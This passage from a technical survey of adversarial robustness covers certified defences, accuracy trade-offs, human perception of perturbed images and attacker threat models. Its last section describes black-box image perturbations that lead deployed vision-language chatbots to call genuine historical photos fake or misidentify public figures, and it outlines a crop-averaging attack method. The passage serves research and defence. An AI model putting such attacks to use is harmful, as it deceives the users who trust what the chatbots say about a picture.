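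The compute estimate is a very long extrapolation, so a small error in the fitted exponents could change it by several powers of ten. It also assumes that designs and training methods stay the same. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer scored 1.3 points higher than the best WideResNet in the study, so the constants probably differ between designs. The prediction of slow progress has more support, because the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench rose by only about four points from 2023 to 2026.

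### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate a similar network is without adversarial training. Bunzel collected this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The second-to-last column shows how far the average robust network's clean accuracy falls below that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last column shows how far it falls below that of the best ordinary network on record.

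| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap to similar design | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |

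Comparing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of similar design gives a better estimate of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unperturbed inputs than comparing it with the best ordinary networks, which may also be larger or have learned from more data. The estimate is still imperfect, because for about half of the 186 networks Bunzel found no published result for exactly the same design and used a related one.

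The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 8/255 average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network.

An adversarially trained network's error curve starts higher than an undefended network's, but the undefended curve soon overtakes it. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the difference at budget zero was 7.9 points. An undefended CIFAR-10 network can lose about 34 points of accuracy over the first brightness level, while an adversarially trained one loses about four. At those rates, the two curves cross at roughly a quarter of a level. Adversarial training therefore reduces error under almost any deliberate white-box attack, but someone who expects no attacks gets more errors on unperturbed images in exchange for robustness they don't need.

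### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Bunzel cites a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable for some data. Suppose each picture is labelled +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 3,072 weak features, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.018 and identifies the label 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can reverse the average shift of 0.05, so the same classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps 90% accuracy under attack. On this data, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy.

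Other data shows no such conflict between accuracy and robustness. Simple classifiers can separate Gilmer and colleagues' two concentric spheres perfectly and robustly. On MNIST, adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

Photographs lie somewhere in between, and nobody has proved that their labels depend on fragile features in the way the constructed example requires. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from limited data, since synthetic pictures raised both. Their best network has 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 95.2% of Mądry and colleagues' undefended network. A highly robust network can therefore match the clean accuracy that was normal for an ordinary network in 2017.

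They also varied β in the TRADES loss for a smaller vision transformer. If robustness and accuracy simply traded against each other, a larger β should have lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but robust accuracy hardly changed and was lowest at the largest β. Both accuracies fell when β rose above 3, so part of the loss in clean accuracy came from setting β too high, which did not improve robustness.

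But ordinary networks have also improved, and the best now reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. When Bunzel compared networks of similar design, a robust network was more accurate in only two of the four combinations of dataset and budget, by at most 0.4 points. One of those two comparisons relied on a related design, and the other was on ImageNet, where many of the ordinary networks were trained with their original methods instead of later, better ones. A fair test would give both kinds of network the same design, the same synthetic images and equally careful tuning, then check whether the gap in clean accuracy keeps shrinking as the data grows.

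## Proofs of robustness: guaranteed limits on error at each budget

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack could lower that figure. A proof of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so no later attack can overturn it. A proof at 8/255 also covers all smaller budgets, so a network with 36% certified accuracy at 8/255 has an error of at most 64% at every budget up to that one.

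Attacks can miss errors even in small networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a digit "8" with 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points, at a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range. The network still classified the digit correctly, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a "2".

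### Interval bounds on a small layer

Gowal and colleagues used a simple proof method called interval bound propagation. It computes a range for every value inside the network, wide enough to cover all permitted perturbations. If a layer has weights W and constants b, and its inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have

centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU unit, one simply applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

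Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The layer has two ReLU units, A with input x₁ + x₂ and B with input 2x₂ − x₁.

| Unit | Centre | Half-width | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | (1 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

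Say the correct class leads the other class by A − B − 0.4. On the clean picture the lead is 0.4. According to the ranges, it could fall to 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the method fails to prove the picture safe. The picture is actually safe, because no permitted perturbation can reduce the lead below 0.1, its value when both pixels are 0.5. The method's figure is too low because it combines the lowest A, which needs x₂ = 0.3, with the highest B, which needs x₂ = 0.5, and x₂ can't have both values at once.

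The range of each unit in the first layer is exact, since it uses the same worst case as the linear argument. Later ranges are too wide because they are calculated as if the units were independent, and the excess grows with depth. In a layer with 100 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, the output ranges are ten times as wide as the input ranges. Five such layers would widen them 100,000-fold if no ReLU clipped them. A real perturbation has a much smaller effect because it cannot push every unit to the end of its range at once.

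Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight bounds. They gave the correct class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest, then computed the usual loss from these worst-case logits. They mixed this with the ordinary loss and raised the budget slowly from zero, because training was otherwise unstable. Finding the bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

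The trained networks had much tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds proved that the error was at most 68.4%, and an exact method that needs far more computation lowered this limit only to 68.0%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 55.9% against 50.0%.

### Exact verification and its limits

One more step proves robustness in the two-pixel example. Unit A is always on, so only B can switch. The lowest lead is 0.5 if B is off and 0.1 if B is on. Both are positive, so no permitted perturbation changes the answer.

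Mixed-integer programming turns this reasoning into a problem for a standard solver. For a ReLU unit with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, it adds a switch s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The solver searches for the correct class's lowest lead over each wrong class. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* set out the version that Gowal and colleagues used for their exact results.

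Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. It computes a quick lower limit on the lead and stops if that limit is positive. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into "on" and "off", and repeats the calculation for each half. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

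*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had by then handled networks of up to about 100,000 units, and at that size only when training had restricted what the network could learn. The standard test network in 2026 still has only seven layers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) allowed up to 1,000 seconds per picture, and checking the selected CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and hardly changed the comparison between methods. Pictures whose checks run out of time count as unproved, so the certified accuracy may be too low but is still a valid guarantee.

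### Networks with limited sensitivity

A network can also be designed so that proving its robustness takes very little computation. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no logit can change by more than the max-norm of the perturbation. A perturbation of max-norm ε can then lower the correct logit by at most ε and raise any other by at most ε, so it cannot change the classification of a picture whose correct logit exceeds every other by more than 2ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, notes that most standard networks also have some limit on their sensitivity, but its value is unknown after ordinary training.

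SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), meets the max-norm condition by construction because it relies on sorting. Sorting two lists of numbers never increases the largest difference between their matching entries. Running the network once on a picture gives its logit gap, which gives a guaranteed distance for that picture. The distances for all test pictures together give an upper limit on the test error at every perturbation size.

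### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size by changing how they answer. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues later proved a stronger guarantee for it. The method adds bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

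R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With only two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ = 0.25 and 97.7% of noisy copies get the same label, then R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

This is the half-space formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to an error, but here it is a guarantee. For a given p₁, the network whose vote falls fastest when the picture moves by δ is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability for the winning class falls to

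Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Every other network with the same p₁ does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger Euclidean radius from the probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
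2. Run 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p₁ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. Put this limit into the formula, with p₂ = 1 − p₁. If the limit is not above one half, give no certificate.

This took 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p₁ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the cap is about 2.5σ.

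The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so anyone who uses the classifier has to run the network on many noisy copies of each picture. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of pictures. An attacker can make close votes more common with perturbations slightly smaller than the certified radius.

### From a Euclidean radius to a max-norm budget

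A perturbation that changes each of n values by at most ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√n. A Euclidean guarantee of R therefore gives a max-norm guarantee of R/√n. For R = 0.5, this is

- 0.5/√3,072 = 0.0090, or 2.3/255, on CIFAR-10;
- 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, or 0.33/255, on ImageNet.

The next table applies the conversion to Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet pictures, using the best noise level for each radius.

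| Euclidean radius | Max-norm budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying the usual 4/255 on ImageNet would require a radius of 6.1. Because the radius is capped at 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 1.6 times the full brightness range.

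The conversion weakens the guarantees less on CIFAR-10. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) collects smoothing results of 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 and about 25% at 8/255. At 16/255, smoothing certified only 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Two papers from 2020 asked whether a different kind of noise could do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent for every value, symmetric around zero and continuous. They proved that if p₁ is at least one half, the largest max-norm radius that anyone can certify from the probabilities alone is at most

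σ/(2√2·√n) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all n input values. As in the linear argument, random noise moves that sum by about σ√n and an attacker moves it by εn, so an ε of about σ/√n is enough to match the noise. With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 97.7%, the limit on the ε that can be certified is 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77/255 on ImageNet, only 2.3 times what bell-curve noise already certifies. Uniform noise is much worse, since it cannot certify 0.004/255 on ImageNet even if it ranges over plus or minus the full brightness range.

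Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allowed noise that is correlated between pixels. Suppose smoothing has to guarantee a max-norm budget of ε whenever the winning class leads by more than δ in probability. The average noise variance per value must then be at least

ε²n(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

For ImageNet at 8/255 with δ = 0.5, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.61 of the brightness range. Bell-curve noise would need a standard deviation 18 times the range, so the theorem is a much better guide to how the noise must grow with n than to its exact size. Blum and colleagues concluded that certifying a Euclidean radius and dividing by √n is almost the best that smoothing can do.

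Both results assume that the guarantee must hold for every network with the same vote. A proof that also used the network's weights or smoothness could avoid these limits. The limits are also less severe if larger pictures tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue they do. Doubling a picture's height and width doubles √n, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. If the extra pixels add no information, σ can therefore double too. The max-norm guarantee then stays the same, so 4/255 on ImageNet is still far from achievable.

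Other Euclidean certificates shrink just as much when converted to max-norm budgets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales limited-sensitivity networks up to billions of weights, but its Euclidean budgets of 36/255 to 108/255 correspond to max-norm budgets of only 0.65/255 to 1.9/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a network of this kind has 42.5% certified accuracy at the Euclidean budget of 108/255 and 68.8% accuracy under a max-norm attack of 2/255.

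### The best certified accuracies

Recent methods for max-norm budgets combine adversarial training with interval bounds. One of them, AD-CERT, comes from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a "student" of the same design with the loss

(1 − α) × (difference from the teacher) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

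The first term compares the student's probabilities on attacked pictures with the teacher's on clean ones. This mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed limit during training, so robustness is proved afterwards with branch and bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar method, CC-Dist, which compares internal features instead of probabilities. The table includes the CC-Dist result on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Tiny ImageNet has pictures of the same size in 200 classes.

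| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in Melis and colleagues' comparison, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is less than half a percentage point at both budgets. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better at 8/255, with 40.4%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased this to 41.8% by adding synthetic training images.

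Progress has been slow at the larger budget. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% at 8/255 in 2018, and a better-tuned version of their method now reaches 35.3%, half a point behind AD-CERT. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads the same method by nine points. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on test set results. When the team chose the settings using separate pictures, every method did worse. The proofs for the test pictures still hold, but the published percentages overstate what to expect on new pictures.

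### Why proofs lag behind attacks

For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, the true robust error lies between 31.6% and 34.9% at 2/255, and between 63.3% and 64.2% at 8/255. Each gap comes from the few images on which AutoAttack found no error and the verifier found no proof within its time limit. The gap is narrower at 8/255, probably because interval bounds are closer to exact in networks trained for that budget, as they were in the networks of Gowal and colleagues.

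The gap is much larger between networks trained for proofs and networks trained only against attacks. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 has 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, so making the student provable lowered clean accuracy by 19.9 points and accuracy under attack by 5.3 points. Yet the verifier could not prove any of the first ten pictures safe for the teacher, even with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma tried 500 pictures on similar teachers and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, although the teachers' accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3% and 41.6%.

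In adversarially trained networks, too many ReLU units can switch on or off within the budget, so quick bounds are loose and branch and bound runs out of time. Training for tight bounds makes networks easier to check by restricting them, often so much that they fit ordinary pictures poorly. The CIFAR-10 networks with the best proofs at 8/255 classify only about 55% of ordinary pictures correctly. The strongest adversarially trained networks, which are much larger, classify a higher percentage correctly even under attack.

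## What a max-norm budget says about human perception and real attacks

Robust error is meaningful only if a picture still shows the same thing after every perturbation within the budget. The grey-square attack breaks this assumption at a budget of half the full brightness range. Most researchers assumed that the label stays correct at 8/255, but attacks on the strongest networks have produced exceptions. Researchers also disagree about whether real attackers have any reason to keep their changes this small.

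### Digits that change within the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change which digit people see in MNIST images without exceeding a max-norm budget. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the changes. They also made some images by hand. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label.

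| Budget | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 of the pixel range | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 of the pixel range | 37% | 88% |

People can often read a digit through random noise of 0.3, but deliberate changes of the same size can turn it into another digit, and a network that keeps its original answer is then wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label, which no longer fitted the image. In their tests, more robust networks disagreed with people more often on such images.

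A better measure of distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. With a perfect measure, pictures of the same class would always be closer together than pictures of different classes, so anyone could classify a new picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### The human study at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 0.03 instead of 0.4. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team labelled the altered pictures and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the altered pictures.

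On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered pictures, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would read the other 7,371 pictures correctly, as the network had. Under that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the plateau they predict for networks.

The attack caused only part of the missing 9.5 points. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, so the raters must also have misread roughly 11% to 15% of the originals. Mistakes like these could account for three or four of the 9.5 points.

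Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the pictures that no longer fitted their labels. They called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label, and they found 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and the other pictures showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the average human accuracy to 96.5%.

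The three raters were a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent. Nobody checked the other 7,371 pictures, and the attack may have changed what some of them show. In those cases, the network would be scored as correct for keeping a label that no longer fits. The 90% also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack followed the network's gradients, not those of human vision.

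*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two similar cases at 8/255. The attacks made a defended network label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the network, though two images are too few to show how common this is.

Perturbations can also be visible without changing the label. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested but noticed those of 4.8 levels fairly often. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not reliably keep perturbations invisible.

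### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on undefended and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They perturbed photographs of nine kinds of animal and showed each perturbed image to online participants for a fifth of a second. Perturbations with a Euclidean size of 30 changed about 90% of people's answers when made with one of the robust networks, but had almost no effect when made with the undefended network. When the attack on the robust network targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

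That Euclidean size corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value, five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so these rates do not apply at that smaller budget. The two kinds of network can still be compared, because both attacks had the same budget.

An attack changes whatever the network is most sensitive to. An undefended network responds strongly to faint patterns that people do not notice, so the attack can succeed using those alone. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity. The attack then has to alter shapes and textures that the network still uses, many of which people use too.

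The gradients support this explanation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, report that changing a picture to maximise the score of a chosen class usually produces a grainy copy of the original with an ordinary network, and a picture resembling the chosen class with an adversarially trained one. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, so it does not depend on adversarial training. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes it to "off-manifold robustness". Natural pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures, and a robust network responds little to changes that lead out of that part. The changes that still affect it mostly lead towards other natural-looking pictures.

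The selection of pictures probably adds to the effect. A strong network fails on relatively few pictures, and many of these were likely already so ambiguous that a small change could alter what they show.

Robust networks still categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, then asked sixty people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

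The figure of about 50% is partly a result of the design. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with a given person on each picture, so the four classifiers must average about 50%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

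### What real attackers need

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether small perturbations matter for security. They found more than fifty defence papers that used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it only within a norm limit. They then sorted plausible attackers by what each needs.

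| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| Keep the content of a given picture | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Deliver some particular kind of content | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

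Attackers in the last four rows can make large, obvious changes. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier, because it raises the clean error.

They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was the strongest known defence on that dataset. Changing only background pixels, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to 0% while leaving the digits readable. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

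Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, not just on how many errors exist, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. For example, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under PGD by 42.3 points. The training therefore reduces total errors only if more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of the network's inputs are attacks of that kind.

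Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, concede that norm limits match real threats poorly and that robustness within them does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that a network that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. A precise limit also lets other researchers test a claim and refute it. And attacks can reveal rare failures that random testing would miss. If a fault occurs once in a billion trials, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

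Their main argument is strong when the attacker controls the image file, because anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is weaker when the attacker alters a road sign, because they cannot set each pixel that a moving camera will record. Bad results at 8/255 are therefore a warning for any system that accepts files from strangers, although good results cannot show that a system is secure.

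### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks against one type of attack and tested them against others, using 100 ImageNet classes. They used 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited the max-norm, the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute changes, respectively. The fourth limited changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores, and the fifth slightly stretched and warped the image.

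Robustness carried over unevenly between attacks. Training against strong bending generally improved accuracy on strongly bent pictures but lowered it under all the other attacks. Compared with the customary max-norm training, training with a Euclidean limit gave slightly lower accuracy under max-norm attacks but higher accuracy under every other type, so max-norm training was not the best general defence in this experiment. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) later added four new attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

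Some of these conflicts may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a trade-off between resisting max-norm noise and resisting small shifts, for a simple task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A network that relies on the strong feature can resist max-norm noise, but shifting the picture by up to three pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A network that ignores those positions resists the shift but depends on weak features that a small max-norm perturbation can reverse. Nobody has shown that the same trade-off is unavoidable for photographs.

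Adversarial training can help more with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, as it did on Mouton and colleagues' tissue samples. Visible obstructions remain a weakness of many networks. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric masks over pictures from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while many models' accuracy fell sharply, often starting at the easy level. One adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 held up much better.

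Averages over several types of attack can hide serious failures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks. It also cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the strongest attacks included, and a strong enough attack can change what the picture shows.

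### Perturbed images and deployed models

Chatbots that answer questions about pictures may provide the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler tricks would have worked in most earlier scenarios. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine assumes that it is responding to the picture they see. A faint perturbation can make the chatbot respond as if the picture showed something else, while giving the user no visible reason to doubt the answer. The change only has to be small enough that nobody becomes suspicious, even if it is detectable.

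Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial and openly available models without using their weights, usually with a budget of 8/255. When they perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events and showed them to six models, the share of answers that called the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini 3 model. Given 90 altered portraits of public figures, four models failed to identify the real person 84% to 96% of the time and named the person the attacker had chosen 22% to 54% of the time. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read the text, and some needed a budget of 32/255.

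Newer models remain vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 40% and 85% with an earlier method. The new method averages the gradients from several crops of the picture at each step, because gradients from single crops point in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlap.

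Zhang and colleagues used budgets far above 1/255, the size at which white-box attacks removed almost all of CLIP's accuracy. Neither team could use the commercial models' own gradients, so damaging perturbations exist at least as often as their attacks succeeded.
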